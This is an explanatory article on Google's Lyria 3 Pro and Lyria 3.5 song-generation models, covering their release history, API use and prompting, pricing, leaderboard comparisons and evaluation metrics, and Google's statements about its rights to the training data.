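Lyria 3.5 doesn't appear to make longer songs than its predecessor, Lyria 3 Pro, which had a three-minute limit. Google's *Generate music with Lyria 3.5* gives the length of the new model's songs as "a couple of minutes". Google does promise that users who need a track of a certain length, say to fit a video, are more likely to get it.

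In early September Google extended Lyria 3.5 to the Gemini app and the Gemini API. The API changelog dates the release to 3 September, and Google's public announcement, *Create your best tracks yet with Lyria 3.5 in Gemini* (2026), followed a day later. All Gemini app users got the model on the web and on phones, whereas Google had previously started with subscribers. They could choose short or longer tracks, with or without vocals, and start from templates for things like birthday songs. Google also made Lyria 3.5 available in AI Studio and Google Vids.

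Google reorganised the developer versions of Lyria 3.5 within a day of releasing them. *Gemini Docs* (2026), Tech Dev Notes' log of changes to Google's documentation, recorded two new preview models, Lyria 3.5 Clip and Lyria 3.5 Pro, on the evening of 3 September. By the next morning, the log showed that Google had removed both and offered a single model, Lyria 3.5, for full songs. Developers who wanted short clips had to use Lyria 3 Clip again. Lyria 3.5 therefore directly replaces Lyria 3 Pro, while the older 30-second model remains in Google's current range.

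In mid-September Google changed the label on Lyria 3.5 from preview to generally available, its term for a finished product. Lyria 3 Pro never reached that stage.

### Lyria 3 Pro in December 2026

Google still offers Lyria 3 Pro on its cloud platform, according to documentation it last updated on 24 November. The documentation lists the model as a preview, released on 25 March 2026, with no retirement date. The cloud platform was the only launch product that Google left out of its September announcement of Lyria 3.5, which may be why the older model is still available there.

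Lyria 3 Pro's status in the Gemini API is less clear. On 3 September Google began to describe it as a previous-generation model and named a version of Lyria 3.5 as its replacement on its deprecations page, which lists the models it is phasing out. A prompt-writing guide that Tech Dev Notes recorded on 17 September covered Lyria 3.5, Lyria 3 Clip and Lyria RealTime but not Lyria 3 Pro. By the end of October Google's main guide to music generation had dropped Lyria 3 Pro too.

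Google doesn't seem to have announced a shutdown of Lyria 3 Pro, so programs written for it in the spring may still work even though it has disappeared from the guides. Google's API changelog contained no shutdown notice up to 13 October. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* has none in its later entries, from 27 October to 3 December, although Google announced the retirement of several other models in them. A developer starting now has little reason to choose Lyria 3 Pro over Lyria 3.5.

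If Google does set a shutdown date, customers may have little time to switch. Google announces the retirement of preview models at least two weeks ahead, according to a reply in *Gemini 3 Flash Preview support lifecycle*, a thread on its developer forum. For example, Google's documentation listed no shutdown date for three preview versions of its Veo 3.1 video model until late September. On 30 September, Tech Dev Notes recorded a date of 22 October, about three weeks away.

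Gemini app users have probably already moved to Lyria 3.5. Google announced it for everyone in the app and didn't mention an option to keep using Lyria 3 Pro.

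## How do developers generate a song with it?

A developer's program sends Google a written prompt and gets back a finished song and its lyrics as text. The program has few settings to choose, so the developer has to specify nearly everything in the prompt, including the tempo and length. Google now steers developers towards Lyria 3.5, but the procedure it introduced for Lyria 3 Pro has hardly changed.

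### The two models

Developers can call two models that Google added to the Gemini API on 25 March 2026, `lyria-3-pro-preview` for full songs and `lyria-3-clip-preview` for 30-second clips. In its launch post for developers, Google recommended Pro for polished, full-length tracks and Clip for quick prototypes, background loops and social media. Pro songs can last approximately three minutes, or exactly 184 seconds according to Google Cloud's *Vertex AI release notes*.

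Clip is faster and costs half as much per request, but only Pro lets the developer influence the length. Google advises developers to test their prompts on Clip before they pay for a full song. That makes sense for checking the genre, instruments and voice, which a listener can judge in half a minute, but a clip is too short to test the structure of a whole song.

### One request from start to finish

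The developer first needs an API key, a secret string of characters that Google uses to identify which account to charge. Lyria 3 has no free tier, so the key must belong to a paying account, even in AI Studio, which is otherwise free to use.

A short program in the Python language is enough to make a song:

```python
import os, base64
from google import genai

client = genai.Client(api_key=os.environ["GEMINI_API_KEY"])
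song = client.interactions.create(
    model="lyria-3-pro-preview",
    input="A two-minute sea shanty about a lost umbrella, sung by a male choir.",
)

with open("umbrella.mp3", "wb") as file:
    file.write(base64.b64decode(song.output_audio.data))
print(song.output_text)
```

The line that starts with `client` identifies the account. The `create` command then sends the model's name and the prompt to Google. To include pictures, a developer replaces the prompt with a list containing the text and up to ten images.

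Google's servers check the prompt before they make any music. According to Google's *Generate music with Lyria 3*, the main guide for developers, safety filters block requests for a specific artist's voice or for copyrighted lyrics. If the prompt passes, the response contains the audio and either the lyrics or a description of the song's structure in JSON, a common format for structured data. The audio arrives in base64, a way of writing a file as ordinary characters, so the developer's program decodes it and saves it as an MP3.

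Developers can use the model through two interfaces. The program above uses the Interactions API, which Google introduced in December 2025 for all its Gemini models. The older method, `generateContent`, returns the same content in a different structure. When Lyria 3 Pro came out, Google told developers in its documentation for DeepMind models to request both audio and text explicitly when using `generateContent`. A program that didn't request text got no lyrics.

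The newer interface was also less stable. According to its changelog, Google announced on 6 May that it would rename the part of the response that holds the results from `outputs` to `steps`. It removed the old format on 8 June. Anyone who wrote a program that used `outputs` in March therefore had to revise it within eleven weeks of the launch.

Pro can produce WAV files on request, which developers may prefer if they plan to edit a song further. WAV usually stores sound without loss, while MP3 keeps files small by discarding detail that most listeners won't miss. Google's instructions for requesting WAV were unclear. In its June guide, Google told developers to set the response format, but the example specified only "audio". The Lyria 3.5 guide gives the value `AUDIO_WAV`.

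Google has also published two different sample rates for the output. The changelog entry for the launch listed 48 kHz stereo, and the guide at the time gave the same rate. By June the guide gave 44.1 kHz, the rate used on CDs. The changelog doesn't mention a change to the model, so the first figure may have been wrong. Most people can't hear the difference, but video usually has sound at 48 kHz, so a developer making soundtracks should check the file and convert it if necessary.

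### The planning step

Google's guide describes the model as reasoning through the song's structure (intro, verses, chorus and bridge) before it generates audio. The guide also mentions a "prompt rewriter", which interprets the developer's instructions.

The model card does not describe this step, but the guide gives good reason to think Lyria 3 resembles the planner-renderer systems. It is unclear how detailed the plan is. It could be a list of sections with lyrics, or it could include something closer to a melody.

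Developers can't see the rewritten prompt or the model's intermediate reasoning, so if a song lacks the accordion they asked for, they can't tell whether the rewriter dropped it or the audio model failed to produce it. They can partly check for other problems by reading the returned lyrics and structure. A requested bridge that is missing from that text suggests a planning problem, while one that appears in the text but not in the recording suggests a problem with the audio.

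### What a prompt can control

Tempo and key are the simplest controls. A prompt can ask for "120 BPM" (beats per minute) or "G major", or use looser words such as "slow" and "bright". The launch post said developers could set the tempo "with high accuracy", but its examples were "Fast" and "slow". Google Cloud's *Lyria music generation prompt guide* allows both numbers and words. None of this documentation gives a margin of error, so a developer who needs exactly 120 BPM, for example to match dance steps in a game, has to measure the result.

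Developers write all such instructions as requests in ordinary language. Pika, a company that resells access to Google's model, notes that the model has no separate parameter for duration, no negative prompt and no seed. A negative prompt is a list of things to avoid, which many image generators accept in a separate field. With Lyria 3 Pro, developers have to put an instruction such as "no drums" in the prompt itself, and the model may misinterpret it.

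A seed is a number that fixes the random noise a diffusion model starts from. Programs that accept a seed can usually reproduce an output. Without one, the same prompt can produce a different song each time, as Google acknowledges in its guide, so developers have to save the file of any track they like.

Google's guides differ slightly on how to specify the language of the lyrics. The developer guide recommends writing the prompt in that language, so a request for a French song should be in French. *Ultimate prompting guide for Lyria 3 models* (Nguyen and Chinoy, 2026) instead names the language in an English prompt. One of its examples asks for Japanese vocals, and another for a duet in which a man sings in English and a woman in French. Naming the language is the only practical option for a song that mixes two languages. The guide lists eight supported languages, the same ones as in the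 Gemini app.

Developers can give the model a theme and let it write the lyrics, or they can supply the exact words. Google recommends separating supplied lyrics from the musical instructions, since the model might otherwise sing the instructions or treat a lyric as a direction. Nguyen and Chinoy put "Lyrics:" before the words. Tags in square brackets, such as `[Verse]` and `[Chorus]`, show which section each line belongs to.

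In the prompt, developers can specify a male or female voice, a range such as baritone or soprano, and a texture such as gravelly or breathy. They can also ask for the voice to change during the song. In one of Nguyen and Chinoy's examples, a jazz singer starts out confident and becomes calmer and quieter. For a song without singing, developers write "instrumental", and Google's own examples often also include "no vocals".

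Developers can use timestamps to control when each part of a song starts or how long it lasts. They write a time or a range of times in square brackets, followed by a description of the instruments or lyrics for that part. Google calls the feature time-aligned lyrics. Nguyen and Chinoy suggest it for scoring videos and for songs that change genre. Their longest example opens with a gospel choir, adds a hip-hop beat at 15 seconds and a rapper at 30 seconds, and ends on a choir chord at exactly three minutes.

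AI Studio offers the same kind of control through a form. In text mode, the user describes the whole song at once and can specify details such as tempo and key. In composer mode, the user builds the song from separate sections and sets the timing, intensity and description of each. Composer mode is easier than writing timestamps by hand, and a beginner using it is less likely to leave a gap between sections.

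Images influence the music's mood and style, and can also supply a story. Nguyen and Chinoy attach several pictures and ask for a Bollywood song whose lyrics follow the pictures' story. They add that developers can also send PDF files on Google's cloud platform.

Image input seems to contradict the model card, where Google DeepMind lists text as the only input. The card probably isn't out of date, because Google DeepMind updated it in March, the same month Google offered image input to developers. More likely, the card covers only the music model, while the API also includes the prompt rewriter, which could turn an image into a written description. The Gemini app reportedly handles photos this way. If the API does too, developers may get better results by describing the important parts of a picture in the prompt than by relying on the system to notice them.

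As with Lyria 3.5, a follow-up prompt can't correct a finished song. The developer has to revise the original prompt and generate the whole song again, and may lose a melody worth keeping.

### A prompt for a three-minute song

The following example combines most of these controls:

```
A warm folk-pop song about catching the last ferry home.
96 BPM, D major, about 3 minutes long.
Acoustic guitar, double bass, brushed drums, accordion.
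Low, slightly husky female voice, singing in English.
```

[0:00 - 0:10] Intro: guitar alone, no singing.
[0:10 - 0:40] Verse 1: voice and bass enter. Words about running through rain.
[0:40 - 1:00] Chorus: drums and accordion enter.
[1:00 - 1:30] Verse 2: melody of verse 1. Words about the harbour lights.
[1:30 - 1:50] Chorus: same words and melody, now with backing singers.
[1:50 - 2:10] Bridge: drums stop, new melody, voice almost a whisper.
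[2:10 - 2:50] Final chorus: sung twice, everyone at their loudest.
[2:50 - 3:00] Outro: guitar repeats the intro and ends on a held chord.

Lyrics:
[Chorus]
Hold the boat, I'm nearly there,
Salt and rain are in my hair.
Hold the boat a minute more,
I can see the open door.
```

| Line | What it controls |
|---|---|
| "A warm folk-pop song…" | Mood, genre and the subject of the lyrics |
| "96 BPM…" | Tempo, key and total length |
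| "Acoustic guitar…" | Instruments, which the model would otherwise choose to suit the genre |
| "Low, slightly husky…" | The singer's range, texture and sex, and the language |
| Intro | A ten-second opening without vocals |
| Verse 1 | When the singing starts, and a theme for words the model writes |
| Chorus at 0:40 | A fuller sound to set the chorus apart from the verse |
| Verse 2 | A repeated melody with new words |
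| Chorus at 1:30 | The return of the chorus, with one addition |
| Bridge | A contrast in melody and volume |
| Final chorus | The loudest part of the song, twice as long as the earlier choruses |
| Outro | An ending that recalls the opening, so that the song doesn't just stop |
| "Lyrics:" and "[Chorus]" | Where the supplied words begin, and which section they belong to |
| The four lyric lines | The exact words of every chorus |

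The times in the prompt fit the tempo. At 96 beats per minute, a four-beat bar lasts 2.5 seconds. The ten-second intro is four bars long. Each verse is twelve bars and each of the first two choruses is eight, which leaves two bars for each line of the lyrics. The whole song takes 72 bars, or exactly 180 seconds.

At 100 beats per minute, a bar would last 2.4 seconds, so a 30-second verse would end in the middle of the thirteenth bar. The model would then have to change the tempo, miss the timestamp, or cut a bar short. Google's guides don't explain how the model handles such conflicts, so it is safer to avoid them.

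The prompt also relies on negation ("no singing") and on events in a set order, both of which MusicLM handled poorly. Google says timestamps can specify "exactly what happens at specific moments", but it claims only that a prompt can "influence" the total length.

A prompt could be far longer than this one. *Gemini — Lyria (music generation)*, from the documentation for LiteLLM, a program that connects software to many AI providers, gives an input limit of 131,072 tokens, about the length of a novel. Tokens are pieces of text, usually a little shorter than a word.

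### Prices

Google's pricing page lists Lyria 3 Pro at $0.08 per song and Lyria 3 Clip at $0.04 per clip. The price of a song doesn't depend on its length. At the full 184 seconds, Pro costs about 2.6 cents per minute of music, compared with 8 cents for Clip.

Each usable song costs more than the price of one generation, because developers also pay for the attempts they reject. A developer who keeps one song in five spends $400 to get a thousand good ones. Trying a prompt on Clip first saves only four cents per attempt, so the main benefit may be speed.

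Music is still cheap for generated media. The same page lists the cheapest version of Google's Veo 3.1 video model at $0.05 per second, or $9 for three minutes of footage, and a song to accompany it would cost less than a hundredth of that. For many products, paying people to listen to the results and choose between them will cost more than generating the music.

Google lists no batch discount for Lyria 3, though it offers 50 per cent off many Gemini models to developers who submit requests in batches and can wait for the results. Google says it doesn't use paying customers' content to improve its products.

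Pika charges $0.064 per request for Lyria 3 Pro, a fifth less than Google. Google says its cloud platform may charge different prices from the Gemini API. Customers on the cloud platform pay only for successful requests, according to Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*.

### Rate limits, regions and terms

A rate limit is the number of requests a customer may send in a given period. Google's pricing page says that preview models may have tighter limits than finished ones, but gives no figures for Lyria. A company that wants to make thousands of songs a day would need to check its own limit first.

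In the two weeks before the launch, Google introduced spending caps for individual projects and for whole billing accounts. Google charges for every request to the model, so without a cap, a faulty program could run up a bill for thousands of songs before anyone noticed.

Google released the models to developers "globally", but a 2025 version of its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* restricted the API to a list of available regions. Developers had to be at least 18 and could not use the API in products aimed at under-18s or likely to attract them. The terms also required developers to use paid services for customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, which makes no difference for Lyria because it has no free version. Customers of the cloud platform can choose the region where Google stores their data, according to Google Cloud's *Lyria*.

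Google Cloud's preview terms allow commercial use of Google DeepMind's model and let customers process personal data with it, subject to their contracts. However, Google reserves the right to change a preview model, and a changed model could respond differently to a prompt that a developer spent weeks refining. This wouldn't affect a soundtrack that a studio has already saved, but it could affect an app that makes a new song for every user.

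### Demonstration apps

Google built several sample apps to show developers what they could make. One generates background music for videos. The user uploads a video, and Gemini 3 Flash analyses it and writes a prompt for a suitable soundtrack. Lyria turns the prompt into an instrumental track.

Gemini interprets the video and writes a prompt, and Lyria composes the music from that prompt without access to the video. A cut at 0:42 can therefore affect the music only if Gemini detects it and includes it in the prompt, although Google describes the music as synchronised. Developers who want the music to follow the action closely should have Gemini write timestamps in the prompt, not just a general description of the mood.

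Another sample app is an alarm clock that wakes its user with a new song every morning. The lyrics cover the date, the weather and the user's calendar events. No existing music library could supply these songs, because each is useful to only one person for one day. At $0.08 per song, full-length versions would cost about $29 per user per year, and 30-second clips would cost half that. A free app could hardly afford this, but a subscription could cover it.

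Nguyen and Chinoy suggest similar combinations for professional work. Gemini can turn a creative brief, a client's description of what a campaign needs, into a detailed music prompt or lyrics. A team can also generate a storyboard with the image model Nano Banana and give the pictures to Lyria, or make a video with Veo and write timestamps to match its scenes.

### Lyria RealTime for continuous music

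Lyria 3 Pro doesn't work well for products that need music without a fixed end, because it delivers a finished file and can't alter it afterwards. A game's soundtrack, for instance, may have to become tense when an enemy appears and stay tense until the player wins. A developer could generate a calm track and a tense one and switch between them, but the two might not share a melody or even a tempo.

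In its guide, Google directs developers with such needs to Lyria RealTime, which generates a continuous stream that a program can steer as it plays. In June, Tech Dev Notes (2026) recorded an index of Google's documentation that lists the model as `lyria-realtime-exp`, alongside the two Lyria 3 models. The "exp" presumably stands for "experimental".

Lyria 3 Pro suits music that people will play more than once, such as a jingle, theme tune or birthday song, while Lyria RealTime suits music that has to react to what someone is doing.

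### Moving to Lyria 3.5

Most programs can move to the successor by changing the model name from `lyria-3-pro-preview` to `lyria-3.5`. Google's guide to the new model has the same example prompts, with the same section tags and timestamps. The limit of ten images still applies.

Programs that make 30-second clips can keep using `lyria-3-clip-preview`. On 3 September, Tech Dev Notes recorded two short-lived model names, `lyria-3.5-clip-preview` and `lyria-3.5-pro-preview`. Developers who copied either one should replace it.

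The same prompt will produce different music on the two models. A company with a recognisable style, such as a meditation app whose tracks all use the same soft piano, should compare them on its usual prompts before switching.

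## How good is the music?

Lyria 3 Pro ranks in the upper half of the commercial models tested in blind listening comparisons. On the current leaderboard for songs with vocals, it is behind Suno and Mureka and ahead of ElevenLabs and MiniMax. But listeners could vote after hearing only ten seconds of each track, so the results are weak evidence of whether a three-minute song stays coherent. Nobody seems to have published a test of that, although longer songs were Lyria 3 Pro's main new feature.

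### Google's evaluation

Google DeepMind evaluated Lyria 3 with human listeners and automated tests. It worked with music experts to put together a broad set of prompts to check how well the model represents genres, moods and instruments, including some unlike those in its training data. It also generated music with several other models for comparison, but the model card names only Lyria 2. The evaluation covered musical quality and aesthetics, vocal quality, audio fidelity (how clear and clean the sound is) and how closely the music followed the prompts.

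The model card gives its results in two sentences. Lyria 3 "improved significantly" on Lyria 2 in audio fidelity, and with lyrics it followed both simple and complex instructions more accurately. Google DeepMind lists musical quality and vocals among the qualities it tested but gives no result for either, so the card doesn't show whether the tunes or the singing improved.

The card also doesn't give any scores, the number of listeners or prompts, or results against other companies' models. "Significantly" could refer to a statistical test or just mean "a lot". There are no separate results for Lyria 3 Pro, even though Google DeepMind updated the card in the month the model came out.

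Google made bigger claims in its launch posts, writing that Lyria 3 Pro "better understands musical composition" and promising developers songs that "maintain musical consistency from the first note to the last". It published no test results for either claim, and song structure isn't among the qualities listed in the model card.

### Turning votes into ratings

According to *Evaluating the Evaluation of Music Generation Models with Generative Psychometrics* (2026), listening tests are still the main way to check the quality of generated music because automatic scores miss qualities such as musicality and emotional impact. In many studies, listeners rate each track from 1 to 5 and researchers average the ratings, but two listeners who think a track is equally good may rate it differently.

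Pairwise tests avoid this problem. A listener hears two tracks made from the same prompt and picks one. *Music Arena* (2025) describes a public website that works this way, giving people free access to music models in exchange for their votes. Software then finds the set of ratings that best explains all the votes, using a statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model. Many leaderboards present the results on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. On that scale, the chance that a listener prefers model A to model B is:

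$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Here $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two ratings. Equal ratings give each model a 50 per cent chance.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, rates Suno v6 at 1144 and Lyria 3 Pro at 1048 on *AA-Music-Vocal v1.1*, its leaderboard for songs with vocals. Suno v6 is clearly better by this measure. With a 96-point gap, its chance of winning a comparison is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−96/400)), so listeners would choose its track about 63 per cent of the time and Lyria 3 Pro's about 37 per cent.

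Ratings can only be compared within the same board. The vocal board rates models relative to MiniMax Music 3.0, which is set at 1000 points, while an earlier instrumental board used Lyria 2 as the reference. Lyria 3 Pro's higher rating on the instrumental board (1102) therefore doesn't show that it is better at instrumentals than at songs.

### Lyria 3 Pro against its rivals

The table converts the ratings on the vocal board and Artificial Analysis' *Instrumental Leaderboard* into expected votes. The conversion uses the standard Elo formula, which is an assumption because the company describes its ratings only as "Elo-like".

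| Opponent | Type of music | Opponent's rating | Votes out of 100 for Lyria 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suno v6 | Vocal | 1144 | 37 |
| Mureka V9.5 | Vocal | 1102 | 42 |
| Mureka V9 | Vocal | 1063 | 48 |
| Lyria 3.5 | Vocal | 1051 | 50 |
| Eleven Music v2.5 | Vocal | 1016 | 55 |
| MiniMax Music 3.0 | Vocal | 1000 | 57 |
| Mureka V9 | Instrumental | 1177 | 39 |
| Suno V5.5 | Instrumental | 1171 | 40 |
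| Suno V5 | Instrumental | 1137 | 45 |
| Lyria 3.5 | Instrumental | 1085 | 52 |
| Eleven Music v2 | Instrumental | 1050 | 57 |
| Lyria 2 | Instrumental | 1000 | 64 |

Lyria 3 Pro ranks sixth of 13 models on the vocal board and sixth of 16 on the instrumental board. Its vocal rating has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1030 to 1066, so the votes are not enough to rank it above or below Lyria 3.5 or Mureka V9. Suno v6 and Mureka V9.5 are clearly ahead. Eleven Music, from the voice-generation company ElevenLabs, ranks below Lyria 3 Pro on both boards.

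Some of these rivals are newer than Lyria 3 Pro, but Suno V5 is a fair comparison because it was already available in March 2026. Listeners preferred Suno V5's instrumentals to Lyria 3 Pro's by about 55 votes to 45, so Google entered the market somewhat behind the leader. *CMI-RewardBench* (March 2026) found that the gap between Suno and other proprietary song generators was narrowing.

On the instrumental board, Lyria 3 Pro won nearly two votes in three, which supports Google's claim of progress since Lyria 2. Neither board supports Google's similar claims for Lyria 3.5. Listeners rated its songs almost the same as Lyria 3 Pro's and slightly preferred the older model's instrumentals. A developer who is happy with Lyria 3 Pro shouldn't expect an obvious improvement from switching.

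Udio is missing from both boards, and other researchers often leave Google out of their comparisons. In the *Qwen-Music Technical Report* (2026), for example, professional raters compared Qwen-Music with versions of Suno, Mureka and MiniMax but not with Lyria. They preferred Qwen-Music to Suno V5 in 55.4 per cent of comparisons and were almost evenly split between Qwen-Music and Suno V5.5.

### What the listeners judged

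According to Artificial Analysis' *Music Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, the current ratings count only votes from its own vetted evaluators, who don't know which models they are comparing. The company adjusts all tracks to a similar loudness, because people might otherwise favour the louder one, and converts them to the same file format. It accepts no payment from developers for a listing or a good result.

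The company asks each model for a track of about three minutes, but an evaluator can vote after hearing ten seconds of each track. Some evaluators may listen to the end, but others may vote before the first chorus and never hear whether it returns. A model whose tracks start well and then lose direction could get a higher rating than it deserves, and one whose tracks build slowly could get a lower one.

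The prompts are also simpler than those a professional might write. Artificial Analysis adds user prompts to its own set only if they are 25 to 200 characters long. That is enough for a genre, a mood and a subject, but not for section-by-section instructions with timestamps. Someone who relies on such instructions could rank the models differently.

Each model also writes its own lyrics, so an evaluator may reject a good melody because of a silly line. The model's lyrics don't matter to developers who supply their own. The company makes only one track per prompt, whereas many users make several and keep the best, so a model whose output varies a lot may be more useful to them than its rating suggests.

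### Fréchet audio distance and text-audio similarity

Researchers also use automatic scores, which are much quicker and cheaper than listeners. The standard score for sound quality is Fréchet audio distance (FAD), which compares a set of generated clips with a set of real recordings. A neural network converts each clip into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes its sound. Researchers then calculate:

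$$\mathrm{FAD} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ are the averages of the real and generated embeddings. The matrices $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ measure how much each set of embeddings varies, and "tr" means the sum of a matrix's diagonal. A lower score is better. If a model made a thousand nearly identical songs, their embeddings would vary too little and its score would be worse, even if each song sounded fine.

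FAD can't rate a single song, and its result depends on which real recordings and neural network are used. With VGGish, a common network, its rankings of music systems barely match listeners' rankings. *MuQ-Eval* (Zhu, Chen and Li, 2026) cites a Kendall correlation of 0.14 between the two. If there are no ties, this means that they put a pair of systems in the same order only 57 per cent of the time, while chance would give 50 per cent. A related score that uses embeddings designed for music reaches 0.62, or 81 per cent.

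Text-audio similarity measures how well a track matches its prompt. The usual tool is CLAP, a pair of networks trained to give matching text and audio similar embeddings. *Human-CLAP* (2025) defines the score as:

$$\mathrm{CLAPScore} = \max\left(\frac{e_{\text{audio}} \cdot e_{\text{text}}}{\lVert e_{\text{audio}} \rVert\, \lVert e_{\text{text}} \rVert},\ 0\right)$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, and negative values count as zero. Since the score measures only relevance, a dull piece of jazz piano can score as high as a beautiful one for the prompt "jazz piano".

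Zhu and colleagues trained a network on expert ratings of clips from 31 music generators to try to approximate listeners' opinions. Its ranking of the generators closely matched the experts', with a correlation of 0.957. The researchers then damaged some of the best clips to see whether their scores would fall. Heavy noise lowered the score in 99 per cent of cases, but a severe change of pitch did so in only 51 per cent and a severe change of tempo in 58 per cent, both close to chance. Shifting the pitch of a whole clip keeps its notes in tune with each other, so the network's failure to penalise that change may not be a serious fault. But the network worked on ten-second clips, so it can't be used to assess the structure of a whole song.

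Automatic scores can differ from expert listeners' preferences. *YuE2* (2026), a paper by the developers of the song generator YuE2, compares it with Suno v6. On SongBench, which automatically scores qualities such as melody, structure and vocals, YuE2 scored 6.96 and Suno v6 scored 6.56. But in blind comparisons, experts favoured Suno v6 in 59.3 per cent of judgements and YuE2 in 31.6 per cent.

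The way the developers chose YuE2's songs may be part of the reason. They generated eight for each prompt and selected mainly by SongBench's musicality score, so the chosen songs included some that the score overrated. That can't be the whole explanation, because YuE2 also beat Suno v6 on SongBench (6.73 to 6.56) when the developers picked the song with clearer lyrics out of two. Suno v5 also scored higher than v6 on SongBench, while the experts' votes against YuE2 suggest that v6 is better.

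Developers can also train a model to do well on a particular score. HeartMuLa, an open song generator, was trained on examples that its developers selected using SongEval, another automatic score. In the same tests, it ranked first on SongEval but well below the leaders on SongBench.

### An automatic test of Lyria 3

*TTM-Bench* (Adorni, Papandrea and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 systems, including Lyria 2 and Lyria 3 but not Suno or Udio. The researchers recorded features such as genre and tempo for 100 commercially released tracks, and a language model turned these into prompts. Each system made 2,000 clips of 30 seconds. Software then removed any vocals and compared the clips with the prompts and the original tracks.

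| Measure | Lyria 3 | Lyria 2 | Stable Audio 2.5 | Stable Audio 3 | MusicGen Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match to prompt | 0.460 | 0.380 | 0.476 | 0.476 | 0.288 |
| Match to genre | 0.665 | 0.647 | 0.676 | 0.662 | 0.645 |
| Match to timbre and tempo | 0.868 | 0.827 | 0.829 | 0.834 | 0.802 |
| Combined score | 0.634 | 0.585 | 0.634 | 0.631 | 0.541 |

Lyria 3 and the two Stable Audio models effectively tied, since the small differences between them didn't persist when Adorni and colleagues repeated the calculation with different selections of the 100 tracks. All three scored well above MusicGen Large, the best of the nine open models. Lyria 3 had the highest score for timbre and tempo, which is consistent with Google's promise of accurate tempo control. But the researchers combined the two features into one score, so a developer can't use it to work out the typical error in beats per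 minute.

The gain over Lyria 2 is independent evidence of better prompt adherence, although Google's claim was about songs with lyrics and this test left out singing. Adorni and colleagues used CLAP both to choose which prompts to keep and to score how well the music matched them, so any flaw in CLAP affects both. They had not yet checked their combined score against human opinions.

Each Lyria 3 clip in the test cost $0.04, the price of Lyria 3 Clip, so the model tested was almost certainly not Lyria 3 Pro. The clips took an average of 11.6 seconds to arrive, compared with 36.4 seconds for Lyria 2 and 5.6 seconds for Stable Audio 2.5.

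### Reviewers' opinions

Hands-on reviews give a better idea of what the music sounds like, but the two most detailed cover only six tracks, all 30-second clips from the original Lyria 3. Gabriele Amante, writing for the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, set out to find the model's limits. Elton Jones of Tom's Guide, who describes himself as a failed amateur producer, used it more as Google intended.

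In *How does Google's Lyria 3 music generator work?*, Amante first asked the model for a Gregorian chant over an electronic beat in 7/8, an unusual metre with seven beats in each bar. The model kept the metre exactly, but he found the result clinically cold, and the choir's voices didn't blend. He then asked for a harpsichord fugue with heavy metal riffs in 5/4, but the metal drowned out the harpsichord. Finally, he asked for very fast jazz that turned into neurofunk, a dark style of electronic dance music. The chords and solos were suitably complex, but the rhythm didn't swing and the electronic part hardly appeared.

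For Tom's Guide's *I made 3 songs with Gemini’s Lyria 3*, Jones made a hip-hop song about a snowstorm, a rock song from a photo of himself with a wrestler, and a house track for a festival. He called the hip-hop song "quite bad" because of the rapping, though he thought the beat was decent. He liked the rock song a lot despite its corny lyrics, and could imagine a wrestler walking out to it. He found the house track respectable but generic.

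Both reviewers liked the rhythm more than the voices, though Amante complained about swing. Amante's second and third tests suggest that the model has trouble giving two contrasting styles equal weight. Half a minute leaves little time to change styles, so Lyria 3 Pro might do better, especially with timestamps.

### Structure, pronunciation and sameness

The biggest gap in the evidence on Lyria 3 Pro is how well it structures songs. Google's guides show that users can request specific sections, a chorus that returns with the same melody, and an ending that sounds planned, but there are no published figures on how often the model produces them. A useful test would have people listen to whole songs they requested and note whether each feature was there.

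Pronunciation would be easier to measure. The YuE2 paper transcribed the singing with speech recognition and counted the speech sounds that differed from the lyrics. The error rate was about 6 per cent for Suno v4.5 and 25 per cent for MiniMax Music 2.6. The paper didn't test Lyria. Google listed clearer pronunciation among the improvements in Lyria 3.5, which suggests it thought Lyria 3 Pro's pronunciation could be better.

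There is even less evidence for the complaint that the songs sound alike. Jones found one track generic, but so is plenty of house music made by people. Researchers could test this by giving Lyria 3 Pro the same prompt many times and measuring how much the results vary, or by comparing its songs for many prompts with a varied collection of real ones. Evaluators who hear one track per prompt can't tell whether the next hundred would sound the same. For an app that makes a new song for every user, that variety could matter more than a few points on a leaderboard.

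## What did Google say about its right to the training data?

In the launch post for Lyria 3 Pro, Google said it had trained Lyria 3 on "materials that YouTube and Google has a right to use" under its terms of service, its partner agreements and "applicable law". It hasn't said what those materials were.

The post doesn't specify which ground applies to which recordings, and the difference matters to musicians. A rights holder who signs a partner agreement can negotiate over training and ask for payment. Someone who accepts terms of service agrees to standard wording, perhaps years before the product exists. Under some copyright exceptions, a company needs no agreement.

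### From "mindful" to "a right to use"

When Google introduced Lyria 3 on 18 February, it wrote that it had been "very mindful of copyright and partner agreements" during training. This was weaker than the March sentence, because a company can be mindful of copyright and still train on songs without a licence. The March sentence makes a legal claim, which a court could find to be wrong.

Google had already used the stronger wording in February. According to MusicRadar's *A fun, unique way to express yourself* (2026), Google first gave a Billboard journalist the "mindful" answer about the training, but when the journalist pressed, a Google representative said the company had trained the model only on music it had a right to use, and listed the same three grounds. The musicians' lawsuit of 6 March therefore can't have prompted the wording, although Google didn't put it in a launch post until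 afterwards.

In February, Google described its partner agreements as something to respect, which suggests that they limited what it could do with its partners' music. In March, it cited them as a source of permission. Both can be true, since a contract can allow one use and forbid another. Google mentioned its terms of service only in the March statement, which was the stronger of the two.

Journalists interpreted the statements differently. Music Business Worldwide took the February post to mean that Google was claiming a right on all three grounds. *Gemini's Music Generator* reported that Google had "licensed" the training data, unlike Lyria 2's. This could be literally true if YouTube's standard terms count as a licence for training, but many readers would take it to mean paid deals with record labels, which Google has not claimed. MusicRadar quoted a critic on X who advised people to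 assume, until Google ruled it out, that the company had used copyrighted work without a licence.

The word "use" is also vague. YouTube has the right it needs to store a huge number of recordings and play them to the public, but that right may or may not cover training a model that makes new songs.

### Terms of service

Complete Music Update's *Google says any music uploaded to YouTube is fair game* explains that people who upload to YouTube grant the company and its affiliates a worldwide, royalty-free licence. Google argues in court that this licence would cover training. If so, Google could have the right to train on every song whose owner has uploaded it.

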